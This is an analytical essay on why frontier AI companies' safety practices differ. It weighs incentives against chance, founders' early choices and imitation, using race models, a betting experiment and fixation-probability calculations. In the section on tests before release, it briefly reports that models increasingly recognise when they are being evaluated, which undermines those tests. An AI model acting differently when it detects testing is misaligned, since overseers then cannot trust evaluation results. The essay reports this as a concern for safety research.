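# Chance, early choices and imitation in the safety practices of frontier AI developers

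## The question and the companies it concerns

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their *safety practices* are the things they regularly do to reduce harm from their models, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release. These practices differ a good deal, even between companies that buy similar chips, recruit from the same pool of researchers and compete for the same customers. The companies also disagree about what the law should require of them. Anthropic took a different position from its competitors on a Massachusetts Senate proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

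Market pressure may explain such differences. They might also come from chance events in small groups, the companies' early choices, copying, or who happened to stay or leave.

### The companies

No official list of frontier developers exists. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers nine companies, which a panel of seven experts grades on safety. The Institute picked them by their models' rank on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and their continued investment, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are American or American-owned. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

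The first five matter most here because they have published safety policies detailed enough to compare. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Anthropic grew out of one of OpenAI's early internal splits, as Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* recounts. It listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023.

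Out of a possible 4.3, the panel gave Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. The panel worked mostly from public documents, so a low grade can reflect secrecy as well as neglect, as the Institute acknowledges. Still, the gap between the highest and lowest of these five scores is wide for companies in the same business.

The group's membership is not clear-cut. Six companies signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. By December, the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, included SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in place of xAI.

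### The practices

In a *safety framework*, a company states which model abilities would trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models at its High level, and also during development for models at its Critical level. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

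*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the quality of the twelve frameworks. It finds that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median, so the typical company leaves out many steps that some competitor already takes.

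*Tests before release* are attempts to find out whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help. They also warn that such tests have become less reliable, since models now more often recognise when they are being tested. Companies differ in which outsiders they let test their models, and when. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished their tests only after a period of broad use inside the company. In November 2026 it started a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that places assessors from four outside organisations on its premises.

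A *published model report*, usually called a system card or model card, is released with a new model and describes what it can do, how the developer tested it and what went wrong. The Institute's reviewers found Google DeepMind's cards somewhat less detailed than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the current rules for these reports.

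*Staged release* means releasing a model first to a few users or in a weakened form, and widening access later. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator it feared people would use for disinformation. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and then released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public.

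A *pause commitment* is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic made one in September 2023, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Anthropic dropped the unilateral form of this commitment in February 2026.

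### A short chronology

- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and begins releasing it in stages.
- 2021: Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first safety framework.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
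- May 2024: Sixteen companies agree at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- September 2025: California enacts Senate Bill 53, its law on frontier AI.
- February 2026: Anthropic replaces its unilateral pause commitment.
- August 2026: OpenAI pauses some training and starts rewriting its framework.
- September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.

### Terms

An *incentive* is a gain or loss that a developer can expect from a practice, through customers, investors, staff, courts or governments. A founder's belief that a practice is right does not count, because if every motive were an incentive, incentives would explain every decision by definition.

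A *norm* is a practice that developers follow partly because others follow it or expect it. A practice can be universal without being a norm. If each company tested its models only because its own lawyers insisted, none would stop just because the others did. Companies can also propose a norm before it exists. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

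An outcome is *contingent* if small changes in earlier events could have made it different while the incentives stayed the same. A process is *path-dependent* if where it ends up depends on the order or content of its early events. Some path-dependent processes reach *lock-in*, a state they cannot leave without a large push from outside. *Imprinting* is a form of path dependence in which the conditions and choices at a company's founding have a lasting effect on how it works.

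*Imitation* occurs when one company adopts a practice because another has it. A practice's *fixation probability*, a term from population genetics, is the chance that it eventually spreads from one member of a group to all the others. Imitation is easy to confuse with a *common cause*, an outside influence that makes several companies act alike without copying each other. One example is the White House accord, whose six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. If all six have auditors in January 2027, the accord could explain this without any imitation.

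Most real cases are less clear-cut. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and that it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. From 2026 on, law is therefore a common cause of frameworks. But the frameworks came first, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the California law. Within about two years, a practice that a few companies adopted voluntarily had become part of the incentives that all of them face.

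Chance, persistence and copying are also easy to confuse, since one story can contain all three. If a power failure delays a round of tests by a week, but the tests then go ahead and the model ships with the same safeguards, the accident was random and had no lasting effect. Deliberate choices can have lasting effects without any accident. OpenAI's staff wrote most of the Preparedness Framework by December 2023, and the company was still judging models by it in August 2026, when it announced the rewrite described in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival may copy a carefully argued threshold or a number that somebody picked in a hurry, and a few years later the two will look equally well established.

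Even with good records, it is often hard to tell whether a small event had a lasting effect. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and its new policy lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company said it wanted to avoid rushed testing. The delay may have prompted the change, or it may only have been a symptom of a schedule that the company would have relaxed anyway.

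### What "how far" means

To see how far chance shapes these practices, suppose the same companies faced the same incentives again from 2015, many times over, and only small things varied, such as who sat next to whom, which candidate took which job, and which of two models was ready first. In what share of these reruns would a given practice of today be in place at the end of 2026?

If that share, *p*, is close to 1, the starting conditions and the incentives were enough to produce the practice, and the accidents along the way made little difference. If *p* is 0.1, the practice exists because of something that usually would not have happened. A *p* of 0.5 means that the practice appears in half of the reruns, not that incentives produced half of it. A high *p* does not prove that incentives caused the practice, because the reruns keep the same founders, and a founder with strong convictions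 might produce it nearly every time without any incentive. Separating the effect of incentives from that of the founders would require varying the founders as well.

The answer also depends on how specifically the practice is described. Suppose, with invented figures, that history were rerun 100 times. Some published policy on dangerous abilities might appear in 95 of the reruns, and a policy with a promise to pause in 40. In only 5 might a company that had split off from OpenAI be the first to make that promise. People who disagree about whether safety frameworks were inevitable or a fluke may just have different descriptions in mind.

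Anthropic and xAI did not exist in 2015, when the reruns begin. In some reruns, the quarrel at OpenAI ends differently and nobody founds Anthropic. For companies like these, the question therefore has to be how often some developer in a similar position would have followed the practice.

Incentives, too, are only partly external to the companies. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened California's law before it passed. The companies therefore helped to set the rules that now bind them. It makes sense to hold fixed what lay largely beyond their control, such as the price of computing power, what customers would pay for, how much money investors had, and how ready legislators were to act. Particular laws could then differ in a rerun.

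### One difference, five explanations

Two hypothetical firms, Alder and Birch, sell equally good models to the same kinds of customers. Publishing test results would cost each the same, but only Alder publishes them.

Incentives could still explain the difference, because equal costs and customers do not guarantee equal rewards. Alder may expect a lawsuit in which a record of openness would help. Or there may be room for only one open firm. Suppose publishing costs 2 and brings a gain of 3 to a firm that does it alone, but only 1 to each if both do it. A lone publisher comes out 1 ahead, but if both publish, each loses 1, so exactly one firm publishes. In this second case, incentives explain why the two firms differ but not why Alder is the open one.

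On the second account, the decision was close. Five managers met at each firm and were divided, and at Birch the most persuasive advocate of publishing was on leave that week.

A third possible explanation is that early choices persist. Alder's founders came from universities, where publishing is normal, so they posted the test results of their first model. The firm now has a team that writes the reports, and journalists would ask questions if the reports stopped. Birch's founders came from a company that kept test results private. They did the same at Birch, and nobody there has reconsidered the practice since.

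If imitation explains the difference, the cause lies outside both firms. Alder's managers look up to a third company that publishes its results, and Birch's look up to a fourth that does not. Before accepting this explanation, one would want to rule out a common cause, such as an insurer that covers both Alder and the third company and requires its clients to publish results.

In the fifth account, the outcome depended on a particular person. Alder's head of testing threatened to resign unless the company published the results, and Birch's head of testing, who held the same view, had left a year earlier.

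These accounts can be true together, since the person who mattered may have joined by chance and may have set a habit that outlasted their stay. But they imply different results in the reruns. If there is room for only one open firm and nothing else separates the two, exactly one publishes in every rerun, and it is Alder in about half of them. If each firm's decision is an independent toss of a fair coin, both publish in a quarter of the reruns, neither does in another quarter, and only one does in the remaining half. If the founders' habits determine whether a firm publishes, Alder publishes and Birch does not in nearly every rerun with the same founders, but the pattern does not hold once the founders change. If publication depends on the head of testing, it happens at whichever firm employs that person at the time.

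## The view that incentives set safety practices

On this view, Alder publishes its test results because it benefits from doing so, and it would stop if the benefits ended, whoever ran the firm. Personalities still affect details, such as the wording of a policy or the month of a release, but these effects are only random variation around a level that incentives set. If history were rerun with different founders, that level would be roughly the same.

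There are two good arguments for this view. First, delaying a frontier model can cost a company so much revenue that one manager rarely makes the decision alone. Investors, directors, lawyers and large customers all have reasons to intervene. Second, a founder who keeps paying for precautions that bring no return has less money for chips and researchers than rivals have, and the company soon falls behind the frontier. The companies that remain at the frontier will therefore have mostly profitable practices, even if nobody there ever calculated whether those practices were profitable.

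The events of 2026 add to the case, because many people at the top of these companies said they might want to go slower. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In September, Altman, Musk and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, voiced support for pacing (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Yet the White House accord that their companies signed at the end of that month has no penalties and no limit on speed (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). If leaders' convictions set the pace, agreement among this many leaders might have produced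 at least a shared limit. However, the White House also had a say in the terms, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes as pressing ahead and self-policing.

### A race between unequal teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early mathematical version of the argument. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

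A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range up to a maximum *µ*, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a small gain if *µ* is 10 and a decisive one if *µ* is 0.5.

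Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. Team A happens to have a capability of 1.4 and team B 1.1. How careful they are depends on what they know.

Suppose neither team knows any capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes its AI less safe by *ε*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), which here is 2/2 = 1. Both teams take full precautions, A wins by 0.4 to 0.1, and no disaster follows.

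Now suppose each team knows only its own capability. The best choice becomes *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a limit of 1. In this example that is *c*/2, so A chooses 0.7 and B chooses 0.55. A still wins, by 0.7 to 0.55, but the risk of disaster is 30%. The stronger team is more careful because it expects to win anyway, so cutting safety would mostly endanger that win.

If both capabilities are public, A knows that it leads by only 0.3. If A chose a safety level of 0.4, B could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.1, and would do so because it prefers a small chance of success to certain defeat. A therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, which is its lead divided by the enmity. B can no longer gain by overtaking, so A wins, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

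Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have had, the risk is 0% with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information. Public information raises the risk in close races, where both teams know that a small cut in safety could decide the outcome. It can reduce the risk when one team is far ahead. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.5, for example, team A could choose full safety and still win if it knew its lead, whereas with private information it would choose a safety level of 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues also find that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and *µ* are both low.

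Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams and the other numbers unchanged, the three averages become 60%, 67% and 67%. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the best of five teams is then very likely to be capable enough to be careful. At *µ* = 10, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Halving it in the two-team example cuts the risk from 33% to 19% with private information and from 42% to 23% with public information.

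No team in this model is more principled than another, which fits the incentives view. Enmity (*e*) fits it less well, because a founder's dislike of a rival is not an incentive in the sense used here. Two founders who once quarrelled may race with a higher *e* than two strangers would, so one of the model's main quantities may depend on who the founders are.

In the richer models economists have since built, more competitors mean more haste. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the same resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed and less into safety. In a large enough market, firms race even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off. In Gan's model, three racing laboratories need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human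 scientists, and a common rule would stretch this to 69 months. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and fitted the model to a fast race, so the gap illustrates how strong the effect of competition could be but does not measure it.

The newer results, by contrast, seem to show that openness makes a race safer. In Gan's model, laboratories slow to the jointly best pace if they all publish their research findings at once, because none can then get ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once and cannot react to each other's choices. Whether openness makes a race safer therefore depends on what the companies reveal and whether they can still respond to it.

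### The race as an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a racing game for money. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform, and analysed the choices of 338 of them in 172 pairs. Most of the others had run out of time or failed a comprehension test.

Each participant played the role of a company competing with one rival. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned more within the round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead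 at the end received a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

The winner of a race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a risk of 5%, 30% or 45%.

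From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, 64% in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, but it was not. The 10% group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, against 23% in the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

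Before the game, participants chose among six gambles as a measure of their risk tolerance, and their choices did not predict how they raced. This is some support for treating personality as noise, though one choice of gamble is a crude measure of personality. Participants' indifference to the size of the risk is harder to reconcile with the incentives view, because the risk greatly changed the expected payoff from choosing Unsafe. Two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 units each in the 60% group and only 7 in the 90% group, while two who always chose Safe could expect 59 each in either group.

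The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. In the simpler analyses, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had played Unsafe. The estimate shrank and fell just short of statistical significance in an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, so some of the effect may reflect pairs that were inclined to play Unsafe from the start.

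The effect of falling behind, which gave the study its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result barely reaches significance, and only if the analysis accounts for the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern reverses, and players who are further ahead are more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, and they present them as exploratory. The players also risked only a few pounds of their own money, whereas a frontier developer's accident could harm its competitors and everyone else.

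### Payoffs that favour safety

If incentives rewarded only speed, they would not explain why frontier AI developers take precautions. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that these companies have invested more in safety than any law required, even though rivals can undercut a company that spends money this way. A defender of the view has to explain what the companies gain from this spending.

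Researchers are part of the incentive, because they are scarce and can leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a reckless race with OpenAI, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, posted in support, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that responsible companies recruit more easily, which pushes their competitors to improve. But he also thinks that if Anthropic slowed down, its competitors would find it easier to hire people who want to work at the frontier. If he is right on both counts, precautions help a company recruit only as long as they don't make it fall behind.

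Customers may also pay for safety. Fortune (2026) observed in January that Amodei's warnings about AI fit Anthropic's brand, and that the company's published constitution for its Claude models sets them apart from competitors' products. This is a journalist's judgement rather than sales evidence. A bank also has a more obvious reason to pay for a model that does not leak its records than for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen.

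*Liability* makes a company pay for harm to outsiders. Suppose a $2 million test lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, reducing expected harm by $10 million. A company that expects to pay a tenth of the damage would save $1 million in expected liability and skip the test, while one that expects to pay half would save $5 million and run it. However, courts cannot collect more than a company owns, so the incentive is weakest for the largest disasters.

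Governments can also ask to see a model before its release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). A company that expects outside testers has more to lose from skipping its own tests. The effect would be stronger if customers and courts could see the results. In August, however, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House planned to keep its voluntary framework for vetting new models secret from everyone but the participating companies, which would leave customers and courts with little information to act on.

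A government can also punish a developer for keeping strict safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that War Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" when it resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, while OpenAI, Google and others signed agreements with the Pentagon.

### What the view predicts

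If incentives set safety practices, companies with similar customers, investors and legal exposure should have similar practices. The gap between Anthropic's and xAI's grades in the AI Safety Index seems to count against this prediction. A defender can answer that the companies are less alike than they seem. Perhaps fewer of xAI's customers ask about safety, or a scandal would harm it less. This answer helps only if someone specifies the difference in incentives before looking at the practices. Otherwise the theory rules nothing out, because one can always find some difference between two companies afterwards.

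Practices should also change when payoffs change, at about the same time in different companies, whoever leads them. Early access for the government fits this prediction. By May 2026 both Anthropic and xAI had agreed to it, despite their very different grades. A new chief executive should change little if the payoffs stay the same. A precaution that slows a company down should last only if rivals adopt it too or somebody rewards the company for it.

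If incentives set safety practices, the share *p* of reruns should be close to 1 for practices that benefit the developer and close to 0 for those that do not. This should still hold when the founders vary along with everything else.

### Do the companies want to slow down?

People who explain the race by incentives often call it a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. On this description, every developer would like to slow down but none dares to. Karnofsky disagrees, because he thinks too many of the players do not want to slow down at all. In his view, they doubt the risks or are willing to take them for the chance to win, and would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal because it would improve their odds. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his fears left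 the industry. He has an interest in this conclusion, since it helps justify working at Anthropic, where his wife is president and a cofounder.

If he is right, leaders' personalities matter because a company's conduct depends on what its leaders believe. Two firms with the same customers and investors will behave differently if one chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other puts it at zero.

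One reply is that incentives can drive a race even among developers who want to race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety falls because finishing first brings a prize and precautions slow a team down, whether or not the team enjoys racing. Karnofsky's forecast also partly supports the incentives view, because if so many worried people could leave with so little effect, the industry's pace does not depend much on who they are. He thinks choice matters more for particular practices, since a company at the frontier can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to adopt.

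Another reply is that the players have changed their minds since Karnofsky's July 2025 interview. A year later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among the industry's leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no company could risk slowing down alone. This is close to the situation Karnofsky said did not exist. But an executive who offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until everyone else agrees, so an executive who privately wants to race can make the same offer.

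### The same payoffs can support different norms

A more damaging objection grants that companies respond only to payoffs. In a game with few players, the best choice for each often depends on what the others do, and there may be several *equilibria*, meaning combinations of choices that no player can improve on by changing alone. The race experiment contains an example. Suppose that each player must decide at the start to play Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout, and that the maximum risk is 60%. From the formulas of Fernández Domingos and Han, a player can then expect these earnings:

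| | Rival always plays Safe | Rival always plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player always plays Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Player always plays Unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

Each player does better by matching its rival's choice, Safe or Unsafe. Two Safe players therefore have no reason to change, and neither do two Unsafe players, although the Unsafe pair earns less than half as much. Both outcomes are equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 52% and 92%. Only the Unsafe outcome is stable below that range, and only the Safe outcome is stable above it.

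Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern in a model closer to the industry. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while a safety threshold, representing progress in safety research, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. One possible norm is to race at full speed forever. Another is pacing, in which firms that are level wait for safety to catch up and then advance with it. A firm that falls behind races until it draws level, which limits what its rival can gain by breaking away. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, and it stops being one when the danger is high, where pacing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger both norms are equilibria, so two industries with identical payoffs could end up with opposite norms.

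A defender of incentives can reply that the ambiguity comes from giving the players too few options. Fernández Domingos and Han also let players copy their rival's last move, starting with either Safe or Unsafe. Always playing Safe is then no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can play Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win with almost no risk. At 60% risk, only reckless play remains stable, and at 90%, only starting Safe and then copying does. Each risk level now has a single prediction. But this result is for a game with four strategies, and adding more could bring the ambiguity back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can choose any speed at any moment, and both norms survive.

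The real companies may also be outside the ambiguous range. If their leaders consider the danger small, racing is the only equilibrium, and incentives alone are enough to explain it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the boundaries of the range depend on the danger, on how fast safety research advances and on how heavily firms discount future profits. The companies' leaders disagree about at least the danger. If the industry is inside the range, incentives narrow the possible norms to two, and *p* for either could be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on what the companies came to expect of each other early on.

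## The view that small numbers leave room for chance

When two norms are both stable under the same payoffs, something other than the payoffs must determine which one takes hold. One candidate is accident, which may matter more at the frontier than in most industries because so few companies work there. In a large city, one bakery owner may be ill when the hygiene inspector's letter arrives, and another may happen to hire a fussy manager. Nobody needs to know about these events to predict how clean the city's bakeries are overall, because their effects largely cancel out across so many businesses. Among only four or five AI companies, the effects of such accidents may not cancel out.

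People who hold this view can accept most of the case for incentives. They can agree that payoffs set a centre around which practices vary, and add that a small group of developers can end up far from that centre.

### Averaging over a few firms

Suppose somebody scores companies' safety practices from 0 to 100. Incentives alone would put every company at 50, and accidents move each one up or down by a typical amount σ, the standard deviation. The industry's average weights each company by its market share *s*. If accidents at different companies are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, and a company with share *s* contributes *s*²σ² to the total. The standard deviation of the industry's average is the square root of that total:

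σ√(Σ*s*²)

If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the squares of those shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. They add up to 0.30, and the square root is 0.55, so the industry's average typically deviates by chance more than half as much as a single company does. With 400 equal companies, the square root is 0.05. If σ is 10 points and the chance deviations follow a bell curve, the average falls between 44.5 and 55.5 in about two-thirds of reruns with the four companies, and between 49.5 and 50.5 with the 400.

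*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) applied this formula to whole economies. It argued that the fortunes of individual large firms affect total output, whereas economists had often assumed that the separate fortunes of firms cancel out. In an economy of a million equal firms, each with growth that varies by 12% a year, total output would vary by only 0.012%, while actual fluctuations are around 1%. But large firms dominate real economies. In the United States in 2008, √(Σ*s*²) was 5.3%, the same as for about 360 equal firms, which raises the predicted fluctuation in productivity to 0.63%. Gabaix estimated that the particular fortunes of the 100 largest firms explain about a third of the variation in US output growth. When four firms make up most of an industry, their individual fortunes could affect it even more.

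The formula gives the fraction of σ that remains, but not the size of σ itself. If investors and lawyers correct every odd decision within weeks, σ is close to zero and four companies are as predictable as 400.

Independence is also a strong assumption for companies that read the same news and hire from each other. If accidents at any two companies have a correlation of 0.5, the spread is 0.81σ for the four and 0.71σ for the 400, so the small group's spread is only slightly larger. Most of the variation then has a common cause. In data on firms' sales, *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations* finds that firm-specific shocks matter about as much as shocks common to a sector or country, and that links between firms contribute about twice as much to aggregate fluctuations as the size of the largest firms. By analogy, an accident at one frontier developer may matter mainly through how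 the others respond, which simple averaging leaves out.

The average may also be the wrong quantity to consider. If one company's disaster would harm everyone, the least careful company matters most. On a bell curve, the worst of four companies is typically about one standard deviation below the centre, and the worst of 400 is about three below. So although a small industry's average is less predictable, its worst member is typically less extreme.

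### How a costly practice can take over

When companies copy each other, a practice can spread by chance from one company to all the others, even if it puts them at a slight disadvantage. Population geneticists study this kind of spread with the Moran process. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton, 2026) describes the process step by step, then applies it to people choosing between queues.

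In a simple example, one of five companies has begun a month of outside testing before each release. The practice has a *relative fitness* *r* of 0.9, meaning that a company with it is 0.9 times as likely to be copied as a company without it. At each step, a random draw weighted by fitness picks the company to be copied. A second draw, with equal chances for all five, picks the company that copies its practice. If both draws pick the same company, nothing changes. The steps continue until all five do the same thing.

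At the first step, the tester has a weight of 0.9 and the other four companies have a combined weight of 4. The tester is chosen to be copied with probability 0.9/4.9, or 18.4%, and one of the other four is chosen to copy with probability 80%, so the practice gains a second adopter with probability 14.7%. The practice disappears if another company is chosen to be copied (81.6%) and the tester is chosen to copy (20%), which has a probability of 16.3%. A loss is therefore 1.11 times (1/*r*) as likely as a gain. This ratio stays the same with two, three or four testers, because the numbers of testers and non-testers affect gains and losses equally.

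This ratio is enough to find the fixation probability. The chance that the practice eventually takes over is 0 with no adopters and 1 when all *N* companies have adopted it. Call the chance with one adopter *x*. Since losses are 1/*r* times as likely as gains, each further adopter has to raise the chance by 1/*r* times as much as the adopter before. Otherwise the expected chance of success would change from one step to the next, although nothing new had happened on average. The second adopter therefore adds *x*/*r*, the third *x*/*r*², and so on. All *N* contributions must add up to 1:

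*x*(1 + 1/*r* + 1/*r*² + … + 1/*r*^(*N*−1)) = 1

Summing the series gives

*x* = (1 − 1/*r*)/(1 − 1/*r*^*N*)

With *r* = 0.9 and five companies, the series adds up to 6.24, so the fixation probability is about 16%. With 100 companies, the sum is roughly 340,000 and the probability is about 3 in a million. A practice that makes no difference to fitness takes over with probability 1/*N*, because every company's practice is equally likely to survive.

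| Relative fitness of the practice | Five companies | 100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16% | 0.0003% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 24% | 9% |

A helpful practice is about 30,000 times as likely as a harmful one to take over among 100 companies, but only one and a half times as likely among five. When a practice with no effect on fitness takes over by chance, it also does so faster in the smaller group, needing an average of 20 steps with five companies (four per company) and 9,900 with 100 (99 per company).

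Companies can also abandon a practice. When all five run the tests, a company that stops has an advantage, and there is a 24% chance that all the others end up copying it. If attempts to start and to stop are equally common, and each one spreads or dies out before the next begins, the industry will have the costly practice about 40% of the time with five companies and 0.003% of the time with 100. In terms of reruns, *p* for this practice is about 0.4 with five companies, whereas on a strict incentives view it would be close to 0.

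These results hold only for mild handicaps. At *r* = 0.5, the fixation probability among five companies falls from 16% to 3%. As a rough guide, luck can matter as much as payoffs when the number of companies times the handicap is no more than about 1. With a handicap of 0.1, this product is 0.5 for five companies and 10 for 100 companies. A safety framework that costs a few salaries to write could easily be a small enough handicap for luck to matter, but a pause that gives up a company's lead is probably too large a handicap.

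### Random switching between norms

The Moran calculation uses the same *r* no matter how many companies have the practice. But norms are self-enforcing, as Young puts it in *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015). A company that deviates alone does worse and soon returns to the norm, so the norm changes only when several companies deviate together.

In 1993 Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, published models in which this happens by accident. Bergin and Lipman explain how the models work in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996). In a simple version, every player chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous period. With a small probability, a player does something else, perhaps by mistake or as an experiment. Usually that player returns to the norm in the next period. But if enough players deviate at once, the best reply changes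 for the rest, and the whole group moves to the other norm.

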